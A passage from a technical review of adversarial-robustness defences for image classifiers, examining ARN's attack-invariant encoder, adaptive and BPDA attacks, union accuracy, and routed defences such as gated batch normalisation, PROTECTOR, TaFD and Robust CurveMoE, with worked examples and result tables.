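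These were adversarially trained and certified classifiers, so the evidence about attack discriminators is indirect. But the confusion loss could plausibly have a similar effect. If JSMA often adds or removes short strokes and PGD does not, strokes help identify the attack, and an encoder can lower its confusion loss by ignoring them, even though a short stroke may be all that separates a 3 from an 8. ARN's reconstruction loss helps preserve the strokes of the original digit, but its target is always the original image, even if an attack has changed what the image shows.

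### Testing with fresh attack classifiers

The examples above suggest how to set up the test that ARN's experiments lacked, in which new classifiers try to identify the attack from a frozen encoder's features:

1. Take images that played no part in training the encoder, and attack each one in every way. Keep the failures, so that every attack type has the same classes, and report separately how often each attack succeeded. Put all versions of an image on the same side of the split between training and testing.
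2. Train several kinds of classifier from scratch, including some much larger than the original discriminator. Choose the best on a separate set of images and report its accuracy on the test images.
3. Repeat the test with the correct class as an extra input, which exposes class mixing.
4. Repeat it again with clean images as an additional type, also with the class as an input. This exposes damage that all the attacks share.
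5. Run the same classifiers on the features of an encoder trained without the confusion loss. If they fail there too, there was little to hide in the first place, or the classifiers are too weak to find it.

The class input deserves more attention than it usually gets. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested medical image features that were meant to support the diagnosis of a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. After *LEACE*'s removal method was applied, the features still revealed the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier that saw only the features did worse at detecting tubes than one that knew only the diagnosis, which made the features seem safe. He and colleagues recommend looking at each group separately, because an average can hide one group in which the leak is large. They add that a linear classifier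 is bound to score at chance on the data used to fit the removal, so that result is no evidence of safety. Similarly, an attack discriminator's failure on its own training data is weak evidence, because the encoder was trained to cause that failure.

If two attack types are equally common and a new classifier identifies them from the features with accuracy $a$, the total variation distance between their feature distributions is at least $2a - 1$. An accuracy of 60%, for example, implies a distance of at least 0.20. If the classifier also relies on the image's class label, the bound applies to the joint distributions of features and labels. Accuracy clearly above chance therefore shows that the features are not invariant to attack type, while accuracy at chance shows only that the classifiers tested could not distinguish the attacks. An encoder that produced the same features for every image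 would also keep accuracy at chance, so the result means little without the defended classifier's accuracy under each attack.

A defender who cares only about the training attacks can just measure accuracy on them. The test matters when somebody claims that a defence works because of invariance, especially if they expect it to carry over to attacks the discriminator never saw.

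## Unseen attacks and attackers who know the defence

The argument that ARN should work against attacks it has never seen rests on four premises:

1. What varies between the training attacks is attack noise.
2. What stays constant between them is image content.
3. The noise of a new attack falls within what the encoder has learned to discard.
4. The attacker does not respond to the encoder.

If all four claims hold, the encoder passes on only content, and the decoder can rebuild the image whatever the attack. Zhou and colleagues argue for the claims about noise and content, but concede that a new attack may differ too much from the old ones. Most of their tests use oblivious attacks, in which the attacker ignores the encoder.

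### Noise, content and coverage

The defender applies every attack to the same images, so any difference between the feature distributions must come from the attacks. This is good support for the claim that variation between attacks is noise, but it identifies only the noise that differs between attacks. For example, targeted and untargeted PGD both spread faint changes across the whole image within the same $L_\infty$ budget. Training the encoder to prevent a discriminator from telling them apart does not train it to discard what they have in common.

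Content probably stays constant too, because attackers usually keep their changes small or inconspicuous so that people won't notice them. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the first activation layer of ResNet-110, where they multiplied the difference between clean and attacked features by 10,000 to display it. Yet the same attacks made that network misclassify every image, so these tiny differences must grow in later layers. Damage that all the attacks share also stays constant, so ARN has to rely on its reconstruction loss to remove it.

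The claim about new attacks is harder to defend, as a linear example shows. Suppose the training attacks move images only along a set of directions $U$, and the encoder removes every change along $U$ and passes on the rest. The noise of a new attack splits into two parts,

$$\delta = \delta_U + \delta_\perp,$$

and the encoder removes only $\delta_U$. It cannot learn to remove $\delta_\perp$ from data in which no attack moved images that way, and it may need those directions to represent content. PGD changes brightness, for example, while spatial transformation moves edges. An encoder that discards faint patterns of brightness could still keep every displaced edge, because in its training data the position of an edge was always content.

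Real attacks overlap, since many follow the gradients of the same classifier. ARN also made fewer errors than the other cleaners under spatial transformation. That result supports the method, but overlap does not explain it, because spatial transformation resembles neither of ARN's training attacks.

Zhou and colleagues concede much of the objection when they advise that the training attacks should roughly cover the unseen ones. Under that condition, the method defends only against variations on known attacks. Defenders also cannot measure coverage before a new attack appears. If they could cover the new attacks, ordinary training on the same images might work just as well.

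### Evidence from unseen domains

Domain generalisation depends on a similar assumption. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that without data from the test domain, researchers must assume that some regularity in the training domains also holds there. The paper compares plain training, which minimises the average error over all training images, with eight methods designed for new domains, including the gradient reversal method of Ganin and colleagues and a version of it that matches features within each class.

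"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared training methods on seven image collections, leaving out one domain at a time and training on the others. It tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. It concluded that carefully implemented plain training performs as well as the best methods available. Plain training also beat the best published averages on four standard datasets by 0.8 to 2.0 points, although larger networks and more training data may explain part of that lead.

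Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. This matters for ARN, whose loss weights are a thousand times larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If a defender chose those weights by measuring accuracy under JSMA, JSMA would no longer be an unseen attack. A fairer procedure would leave out one training attack at a time and choose the weights that work best on the omitted attack. But ARN usually trains on only two attacks, so leaving one out would switch off the confusion loss.

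The domains in this study differed in ways such as drawing style and angle of rotation, so its result may not apply to attacks. ARN did better on unseen attacks than the same network trained without the confusion loss, which is the equivalent of plain training. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the REx penalty raised union accuracy. The evidence is therefore more favourable for attacks than for natural domains, but the experiments on attacks were much smaller.

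### ARN against adaptive attacks

A rotated digit stays the same whichever encoder reads it, whereas an attacker can study the encoder and compute a new attack:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|\tilde x - x\| \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(G(E(\tilde x))),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Invariance to attack type is a property of $K$ fixed distributions of attacked images. The distribution of $x'$ depends on $E$ and changes whenever $E$ does, so making the $K$ distributions match puts no limit on the damage that $x'$ can do. ARN's encoder and decoder are ordinary neural networks, which lets the attacker compute the gradient of this loss exactly.

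Zhou and colleagues tested ARN against attackers with different kinds of knowledge. In the white-box tests, the attacker computed exact gradients through the cleaner and the classifier together. Other tests used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which estimates the gradient through the cleaner. The table gives error rates in percent, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

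| Dataset and attack | APE-G | HGD | ARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white-box targeted PGD, budget 0.3 | 99.84 | 62.50 | 58.52 |
| MNIST, white-box targeted PGD, budget 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.95 |
| MNIST, BPDA with untargeted PGD, 40 steps | 72.01 | – | 24.65 |
| MNIST, BPDA with untargeted PGD, 100 steps | 72.75 | – | 24.70 |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA with untargeted PGD, 40 steps | 89.06 | – | 60.47 |
| CIFAR-10, BPDA with untargeted PGD, 100 steps | 89.51 | – | 60.75 |

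Under targeted PGD with a budget of 0.3, ARN misclassified 1.29% of the digits when the attacker ignored the cleaner and 58.52% when the attacker took it into account. Even then, its error was slightly lower than HGD's and much lower than APE-G's.

The result at a budget of 0.5 shows only that the attack works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, points out that an attacker with this budget can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

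Zhou and colleagues also ran gray-box tests, in which the attacker computed images against LeNet-5 combined with a different cleaner, then used them on ARN. At a budget of 0.3, ARN's error under targeted PGD was 1.49% with APE-G as the other cleaner and 2.56% with HGD. These rates are close to the oblivious result, so the attacks barely transferred. But the guidelines recommend a substitute as similar to the defended model as possible, trained on the same data. An attacker who trained a second ARN would probably have a better substitute than APE-G or HGD.

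Neither the white-box nor the BPDA results include an adversarially trained classifier, so its errors here come from the paper's main results, where it seems to have faced attacks aimed at itself. Its error under targeted PGD on MNIST was 8.38%, compared with 58.52% for ARN. On CIFAR-10, its error under untargeted PGD was 51.02%, compared with 60.47% for ARN under BPDA. ARN's advantage over adversarial training under PGD therefore seems to disappear when both face attackers who know the defence.

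The paper reports that ARN cut the error rate under BPDA by 66% on average, but that figure matches only the MNIST results. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was 32%.

### Why BPDA can understate the danger

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, introduced BPDA to attack defences that have no useful gradients, such as cleaners with steps that are not differentiable. Let $g$ be the cleaner and $J_g$ its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. By the chain rule, the true gradient is

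$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u \mathcal{L}(f(u), y)\Big|_{u = g(x)}.$$

A cleaner should change an image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$. BPDA therefore replaces the cleaner's Jacobian $J_g$ with the identity matrix. The attacker runs the image through the cleaner, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to update the original pixels.

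The approximation fails when the cleaner removes the change made by following the classifier's gradient. Suppose a cleaner replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average, and the classifier's loss has gradient $(3, -1)$ at the cleaned pixels. A BPDA step raises the first pixel by $\epsilon$ and lowers the second by $\epsilon$, but averaging cancels the two changes, so the loss stays the same. The true gradient, taken through the averaging, is $(1, 1)$, so an exact step raises both pixels by $\epsilon$. Averaging preserves this change, and the loss rises by $2\epsilon$.

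Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that individual BPDA steps are not exactly correct and that the attack often needs more of them. They also say that computing gradients through the whole system is often enough to defeat a smooth, differentiable cleaner. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call BPDA a last resort, even for non-differentiable defences.

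ARN's results on MNIST fit this account. BPDA caused errors on 24.65% of digits, less than half as many as PGD with exact gradients, although BPDA had the easier task of producing any wrong label. Raising the number of BPDA steps from 40 to 100 increased the error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. That suggests BPDA had converged, but the PGD result shows that a much better attack existed. Zhou and colleagues report no test with exact gradients on CIFAR-10, where ARN's true error could be well above 60%.

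BPDA is still worth running on a differentiable cleaner. Athalye and colleagues note that it sometimes gives a more useful gradient than the exact one, for instance where the true loss surface is very uneven. A careful tester would therefore attack with both gradients and count an image as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

### Putting a cleaner in front of a robust classifier

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of ARN could protect a classifier that is already robust, but a companion paper by the same lead author suggests that this can weaken the classifier. In that paper, Zhou and colleagues put three existing cleaners in front of adversarially trained classifiers and attacked each combination as a whole. All three cleaners made the classifiers less robust, which the paper calls the robustness degradation effect.

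The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly by a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 8/255. JATP (joint adversarial training based pre-processing) is the paper's method, and NRP is another cleaning network.

| Cleaner | Clean images | PGD | FWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 | 43.29 | 24.39 |
| APE-G | 82.54 | 27.35 | 14.17 |
| HGD | 82.64 | 7.86 | 6.97 |
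| NRP | 82.43 | 13.71 | 5.01 |
| JATP | 83.65 | 41.65 | 22.07 |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | 82.45 | 43.89 | 24.86 |

HGD left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged but cut accuracy under PGD from 43.29% to 7.86%. An adversarially trained classifier tolerates many changes within the budget used in its training. The attacked image stays within that budget, but the cleaner's output may not. In the paper's illustration, the cleaner amplified the attack, increasing the average $L_1$ distance between attacked images and their originals from 7.51 to 18.68.

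Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to two causes. The cleaners learn from a fixed set of attacked images made against the classifier alone, and their training ignores attacks that target the cleaner. Retraining APE-G and HGD on attacks against the whole system improved their robustness but did not fully remove the effect.

JATP addresses both causes. At every training step, it computes new attacks on the current cleaner and classifier together. These attacks push the internal features of each attacked image as far as possible from those of the clean image. The cleaner then learns to reduce the pixel error, the classifier's error on the cleaned image, and the distance between the features of cleaned attacked images and cleaned originals. The attack uses features instead of labels so that its noise does not reveal the correct class.

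Training this way recovered most of the lost robustness, but the cleaner added little accuracy under attack to classifiers that were already robust. With the standard version of JATP, classifiers were less accurate than with no cleaner in all nine comparisons, which covered three robust classifiers and three attacks. The version trained together with one classifier and then moved to others improved accuracy in four of the nine, by at most 0.8 points.

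The paper does not test ARN. But ARN also trains on a fixed set of attacked images, made without regard to the cleaner, so it could well have the same effect. Computing new attacks during training should help, and Zhou and colleagues propose this for ARN too. However, it would make training against the attack discriminator harder, because the feature distribution under each attack would shift whenever the encoder or decoder changed, and the discriminator would have to adapt to more changes.

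Some other defences besides cleaners also combine badly with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found several combinations that were less robust than adversarial training alone. One replaced a network's usual activation functions with functions that keep only the largest values in each layer. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0%, but a better attack reduced it to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues explain that if the attack used in training fails to find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

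### Union accuracy

Attackers can also choose among existing attacks, and average results hide how much this helps them. Suppose three attacks each cause errors on 20% of images. If they all fool the classifier on the same images, an attacker who tries all three still succeeds on only 20%. If they fool it on entirely different images, the attacker succeeds on 60%. If the errors are independent, the union error is

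$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 0.488,$$

or 48.8%. The average error is 20% in every case. In general, with error rates $e_1, \dots, e_n$,

$$\max_k e_k \;\leq\; e_{\text{union}} \;\leq\; \min\Big(1, \sum_k e_k\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10, ARN's error rates were 38.94% under AutoAttack, 36.81% under spatial transformation and 24.17% under FWA, an average of 33.3%. The union error, the share of images misclassified under at least one of these three oblivious attacks, could be anywhere from 38.94% to 99.92%. If the errors were independent, it would be 70.7%. The true figure is probably lower because some images are easy to attack by any method, but it can't be calculated from the published results.

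Measuring union accuracy requires only a record of which images each attack fools. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting results this way, partly because a comparison is inconclusive when two defences each do better against a different attack. According to the paper, accuracy under the most effective single attack is often very close to union accuracy. This is less reliable when the attacks differ in kind, as they did for the $L_\infty$-trained MNIST network of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose union accuracy was far below its accuracy under any single attack.

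### How researchers test robustness now

Many recent evaluations combine several attacks, and some also vary the norm and the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, under $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$. It used minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to an image that fools the network. Taking the smallest change found by any attack for each image gives the share of images that withstand all the attacks at every budget in that norm.

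They also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at standard budgets (12 in $L_1$, 0.5 in $L_2$ and 8/255 in $L_\infty$). A network trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks classified 66.5% of the images correctly under $L_\infty$, 64.2% under $L_2$ and 9.1% under $L_1$. A network trained on all three norms scored 35.5% under $L_\infty$, 58.9% under $L_2$ and 41.3% under $L_1$. The first network is almost twice as accurate under $L_\infty$, but union accuracy over the three norms cannot exceed a network's lowest score, so it is at most 9.1% for the first network and 35.5% for the second.

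Rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places. They therefore recommend comparing whole curves of accuracy against budget. Their set of attacks would still leave gaps in testing a defence like ARN, because it includes no spatial or patch attacks. All of its attacks also follow gradients, so they warn that it does not faithfully test defences that hide or distort their gradients.

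*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with testing software, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case accuracy for leading CIFAR-10 models tested under several norms. This is a single author's estimate, but it is consistent with the results Talluri describes from MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models' accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing, even where their average had improved.

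### What re-evaluations have found

Standard sets of attacks are only a starting point, because each defence can fail in its own way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on missing or misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen later defences, most of which had been tested this way, and still substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them with existing techniques. In most cases a simpler attack worked better than the one in the original paper, often because it targeted the component that mattered most or used a more suitable loss.

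Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a classifier that combines predictions from several layers and from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Without adversarial training, it classified about 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, but about 11% under their adaptive attack. The largest single improvement to the attack came from generating images against a version of the network that took a simple average of the layers' predictions, then using those images on the original network. They also averaged gradients over many random runs.

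Zhang and colleagues write that empirical defences, which are tested by attack rather than backed by a proof, have all been broken except those based on adversarial training. Attacks can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of their report overstated the success of their attack because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. They now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

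Of these recent defences, diffusion purifiers are the most like ARN. They add noise to an image and then remove it with an image generator. Talluri summarises a 2025 re-evaluation in which their robustness collapsed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly and allowed for the randomness. ARN has no randomness and its gradients are easy to compute, so a thorough test would be simpler. It would use untargeted attacks with exact gradients on both datasets, add attacks that need no gradients, and compare the share of images still classified correctly under every attack with the same figure for an adversarially trained classifier.

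## Defences that use the attack type instead of discarding it

The best way to classify an image may depend on the type of attack, which ARN treats as a nuisance, a property of the image unrelated to what it shows. Suppose a network must choose between two equally common classes using colour and texture, each of which indicates the right class 90% of the time, independently of the other. A colour attack reduces the colour cue to chance but leaves texture intact, and pixel noise does the opposite. A classifier that can identify the attack relies on the intact cue and scores 90% under both. Without that information, a classifier averages at most 70%, because the cues disagree on half the images and it then has to guess.

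An encoder can remove the attack type from its features without causing this loss. It could identify the attack, use the cue that the attack left intact, and output only the class indicated by that cue. The features would then have the same distribution under both attacks and still allow 90% accuracy. The loss occurs if the encoder discards the type before using it, or if one set of weights cannot handle every attack well. Several defences therefore predict the type and keep separate parameters for each type.

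### Whether one network can resist every attack

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use a simple statistical model of the data to prove that increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation must sometimes reduce robustness to another. Their proof covers perturbations measured in different norms and spatial perturbations. In the extreme case, which they call mutually exclusive perturbations, no two-class classifier does better than guessing on average over the two attacks. This includes a classifier that predicts the attack type first, because it still assigns one label to each image. Separate parameters for each attack type can help only when the conflict comes from the network or its training, not from the data.

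Experiments also show that training against one attack can reduce robustness to others. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformation, which bends an image, sometimes had this effect. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) started with a CIFAR-10 network that resisted $L_\infty$ attacks and trained it further on one attack after another, for three passes through the data each. The changes in accuracy over all pairs of training and test attacks added up to −0.355, so the losses outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most weather effects, blurs and similar distortions, but training on most of those distortions reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

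Wang and colleagues still use a single network. At each step they train it on one of 21 attacks, favouring those that recently lowered the losses under all 21 but still trying rarely used ones. They report better overall robustness with little computation.

### Gated batch normalisation

A batch normalisation layer subtracts each feature's mean over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses averages stored during training instead. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, found that these averages differ markedly between clean images and images attacked under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$.

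Their gated batch normalisation (GBN) stores four sets of averages, one for each kind of image. A small network called a gate reads the layer's input and gives each kind a probability $g_k$. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the layer turns a feature $z$ into

$$\hat z = \sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k\,\frac{z - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Suppose a feature has mean 0 for clean images and mean 2 under $L_\infty$ attack, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 3 normalises to 3 with the clean averages and to 1 with the $L_\infty$ averages. If the gate assigns a probability of 0.2 to clean and 0.8 to $L_\infty$, the output is $0.2 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$. During training the defender knows the type, so they normalise each batch with its own averages and train the gate on the type labels.

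GBN combines the two designs. It uses the type to normalise the features, and Liu and colleagues intend the result to be invariant to the type. But normalisation equalises only the mean and variance of each feature. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the first gate identified the kind of image about 85% of the time and the last about 66%, compared with 25% by chance, so the earlier layers had not removed all information about the type. Liu and colleagues recommend making the gates more accurate, which is the opposite of ARN's aim.

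This network, GBN, classified 48.7% of images correctly under every attack tested, compared with 37.9% for MSD, the defence that merges PGD under three norms. However, some of the results are worrying. GBN scored 50.9% under AutoAttack but at least 58.9% under each of AutoAttack's four component attacks, so each component failed on many images where another succeeded. For MSD, the gap between AutoAttack and its strongest component was one point. A rival network with two sets of averages scored 14.5% under Square alone and 40.8% under AutoAttack, which is impossible because AutoAttack includes Square.

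Liu and colleagues also attacked the gates directly. The network classified 71% to 73% of images correctly under this attack, compared with 58% to 70%, depending on the norm, under ordinary PGD. Trying to fool the gates evidently made the attack less effective at causing errors, so this test reveals little about an attacker who does both well.

### Fooling two stages at once

Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, separate the two tasks completely. In their system, PROTECTOR, a first classifier $C$ predicts the perturbation type, and the image then goes to a classifier $M_k$ trained against that type. An attack on an image $x$ of class $y$ succeeds only if, for some type $k$,

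$$C(x + \delta) = k \quad\text{and}\quad M_k(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

Maini and colleagues argue that an attacker who disguises the type of an attack also weakens it, while an attack of recognisable type is sent to the classifier best prepared for it. For example, suppose a score is the sum of 100 pixel values. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift the score by 10 by changing every pixel. $L_1$ attacks typically concentrate their change in a few pixels. If the attacker has to change only five pixels to pass for an $L_1$ attack, the score shifts by at most 0.5, because the budget still limits each pixel's change to 0.1.

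The protection depends on how accurately each classifier labels images from a disguised attack. The MNIST network that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on $L_1$ PGD misclassified every image under $L_\infty$ PGD. If the second stage contained such a network, the attacker would only have to disguise the attack enough to have it sent there, and might have most of the perturbation budget left to cause the error.

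In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR outperformed earlier forms of adversarial training by more than 5% on the union of $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. Maini and colleagues also report large gains on a wider set that includes spatial and colour attacks.

### Why insensitivity to colour can cost robustness to noise

*TaFD* (threat-aware frequency decoupling; Xie, He and Fang, 2026) extends the design to attacks less alike than those under different norms, such as pixel noise and colour changes. The paper begins with a theorem about why a single network struggles with both.

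The theorem concerns the input gradient $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g \cdot \delta$. Under an $L_2$ budget $\epsilon$, the largest rise is about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, so a shorter gradient makes the model more robust. A colour attack moves the image only along certain directions, which span a subspace $V$. If $g$ is perpendicular to $V$, small colour changes have no first-order effect on the loss.

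The network must still respond to what matters for the task. Xie and colleagues represent this by a task direction $u$ and require $g \cdot u \geq C$, where $C$ is a positive margin. Under $L_2$, the shortest gradients that meet this requirement have lengths

$$\frac{C}{\|u\|_2} \;\;\text{(no other condition)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}_2(u, V)} \;\;\text{(perpendicular to } V\text{)}.$$

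Suppose $u = (3, 4)$ and $C = 1$, with the first axis as the colour direction. The length of $u$ is 5, so the shortest gradient is $(0.12, 0.16)$, with length 0.20. Its colour component of 0.12 leaves the network vulnerable to colour attacks. To ignore colour completely, the network must have a gradient whose first entry is zero. The second entry must then supply the whole margin, which gives $(0, 0.25)$, with length 0.25, and makes the network 25% more sensitive to $L_2$ attacks. A compromise that halves the colour component to 0.06 lengthens the gradient only to about 0.214, or 7%.

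The result rests on three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth enough for a linear approximation to hold at small budgets.
- The gradient must meet the margin along $u$, at least for some images.
- The task direction lies partly in the colour subspace and partly outside it. If $u$ were $(0, 4)$, ignoring colour would cost nothing.

The theorem also measures colour changes with the same norm as the noise and covers only norms strictly between $L_1$ and $L_\infty$. It therefore does not cover the experiments, which use $L_\infty$ attacks and colour changes that can be large. The theorem does apply to a network with separate experts, unless a tiny change is enough to switch experts, because such a network still has only one gradient at each image. If routing helps, it is because attacked images are far enough from the originals to reach different experts, which a first-order analysis does not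 capture.

The theorem also does not show that an attack discriminator reduces accuracy, because it concerns a network whose loss does not change when colours change. An encoder can satisfy ARN's confusion loss even if its features change greatly under every training attack.

### How TaFD groups and routes attacks

TaFD relies on the Fourier transform, which splits an image into slow variations, such as an overall tint, and fast ones, such as fine noise. Norm-bounded attacks put most of their energy into the fast variations, while colour attacks mainly change the slow ones. The system works as follows:

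1. It transforms each attacked training image and separates brightness from colour. It then computes the share of energy in low, middle and high frequency bands, the average hue in each band, and the balance between the two colour channels.
2. It keeps a running average of these numbers for each training attack.
3. During the early part of training, it reduces the averages to four dimensions every 50 steps and sorts the attacks into six groups with K-means, which puts nearby points together. A matching procedure keeps the group numbers consistent from one sorting to the next.
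4. A small convolutional network learns to predict the group from the image.
5. At several points in the main classifier, a special layer splits the features by frequency, using masks that depend on the group. It sends the result through one expert, a convolution reserved for that group, and adds the output of an ordinary convolution that all images share.

The known attack determines which expert handles an image during training, and the small network's prediction determines it at test time. The main experiment sorted seven attacks into six groups, so most attacks had their own expert. Because the groups are based only on attacks, clean images also go to an expert meant for attacked images.

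The main comparison includes two earlier methods for training one network against several attacks. *RAMP* (2024) balances robustness across norms, partly by adjusting conflicting gradients. MNG, from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), trains on randomly chosen attacks and learns to generate extra noise. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-100 images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly. APGD is a self-tuning version of PGD, and ACE is a colour attack. "Plain mixture" means training on the average loss over all the attacks.

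| Defence | Clean | $L_\infty$ APGD | ACE | Average of seven attacks | Lowest of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 51.3 | 25.5 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 1.8 |
| MNG | 71.7 | 4.7 | 30.3 | 22.6 | 4.7 |
| GBN | 65.0 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| Plain mixture | 73.5 | 7.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 | 7.3 |
| TaFD | 76.9 | 13.6 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 13.6 |

TaFD has the best balance but does not remove the trade-off, since RAMP is almost twice as accurate under the $L_\infty$ attack. Going by the last column, an attacker who could choose the attack would still succeed against TaFD on at least 86% of images.

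The baselines may be capable of better results than these. RAMP was designed for norm-bounded attacks, yet on CIFAR-10 it did much worse under $L_\infty$ APGD (3.3%) than under ACE (38.4%). GBN also did far worse under $L_\infty$ than in its original evaluation, although Liu and colleagues used a smaller network and three attack types. TaFD had the highest average in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. MNG beat it in the sixth, by 14.1% to 12.2%.

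The strongest evidence that the attack type helps is that TaFD's average fell from 31.9% to 26.0%, close to the plain mixture, when Xie and colleagues removed the groups and their experts. Using only two groups recovered 3.7 of the 5.9 points. Removing the experts also removed their extra parameters, which might have helped even without information about the attack. But experts alone are evidently not enough, because the average fell to 18.1% when Xie and colleagues kept the experts but dropped the procedure that keeps group numbers consistent. Replacing the frequency masks with ordinary experts lowered the average by only 2.5 points, so most of the benefit came from the routing.

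### Attacks on the routing

Xie and colleagues then attacked TaFD's type classifier. The attacker knew the whole system and tried to cause both a wrong label and a wrong group, with a weight controlling the emphasis on the wrong group. As the weight grew, the type classifier's accuracy fell almost to zero for $L_\infty$ APGD and for ReColorAdv, another colour attack. Image classification accuracy did not fall under any of the seven attacks, and it rose under some.

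They give two explanations for the improved robustness. To imitate another group, the attacker has to reshape the perturbation into something that group's expert can handle. Trying to imitate another group while also causing a misclassification pulls the gradient in different directions, which weakens the attack. The second explanation must account for part of the result, because robustness also improved under ALA, an attack on lightness that hardly ever fooled the type classifier. The experiment therefore shows that this combined attack was weak. A better one might succeed, for example by looking for the weakest expert instead of aiming for any wrong group.

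In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) test an attack of that kind on their own system. They train one network against $L_1$ attacks and another against $L_\infty$, then find a curve of intermediate weights along which the networks still work well. They take four experts from this curve, the ones that do best on clean images and under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. The experts differ in only a few layers, and a router at each of these layers picks which expert's version to use. The routers learn from classification errors, without attack labels. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) had already combined adversarially trained experts to resist several perturbation types.

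An expert that specialises too much is easy to attack. Zhang and Wang therefore accept only networks whose worst-norm accuracy is within two percentage points of the best on the curve. They tested this rule with an $L_\infty$ attack that steers images to the $L_1$ expert and makes that expert fail. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and permitted gap | Ordinary $L_\infty$ attack | Attack through the $L_1$ expert |
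|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 2 points | 19.71 | 14.58 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 points | 22.29 | 9.74 |
| ImageNet-100, 2 points | 41.96 | 38.18 |
| ImageNet-100, 10 points | 47.53 | 15.67 |

Looser selection improved accuracy under the ordinary attack but made the targeted attack far more damaging. The worse system would therefore have scored higher in an evaluation that left out the router.

The targeted attack may also eliminate the system's lead on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Wang report a union accuracy of 18.23% under $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks, compared with 15.86% for the best earlier method, which uses a single network from such a curve. If the 14.58% describes the whole system at the usual budget, its union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is below the earlier method's. On ImageNet-100 the system could keep a small lead, with at most 38.18% against 37.52%.

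### How the two designs compare

ARN, GBN and TaFD all need attack labels in training. ARN discards its attack discriminator after training and works with an existing classifier. GBN and TaFD must predict the attack type of every image at test time, and the defender has to train the main classifier along with the type predictor. This adds some computing time. GBN took 2.0 seconds to classify 10,000 images, compared with about 0.6 for networks without gates. TaFD's training time rose from 49 to about 82 minutes as the number of groups increased from one to seven, with almost no extra memory.

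When an attack is unknown, ARN may pass the new noise to the decoder as if it were image content. A routed defence has to choose among experts that were not trained on the attack, and may choose the wrong one. GBN can reduce the effect of a bad choice by blending its sets of averages, whereas TaFD sends each image to a single expert.

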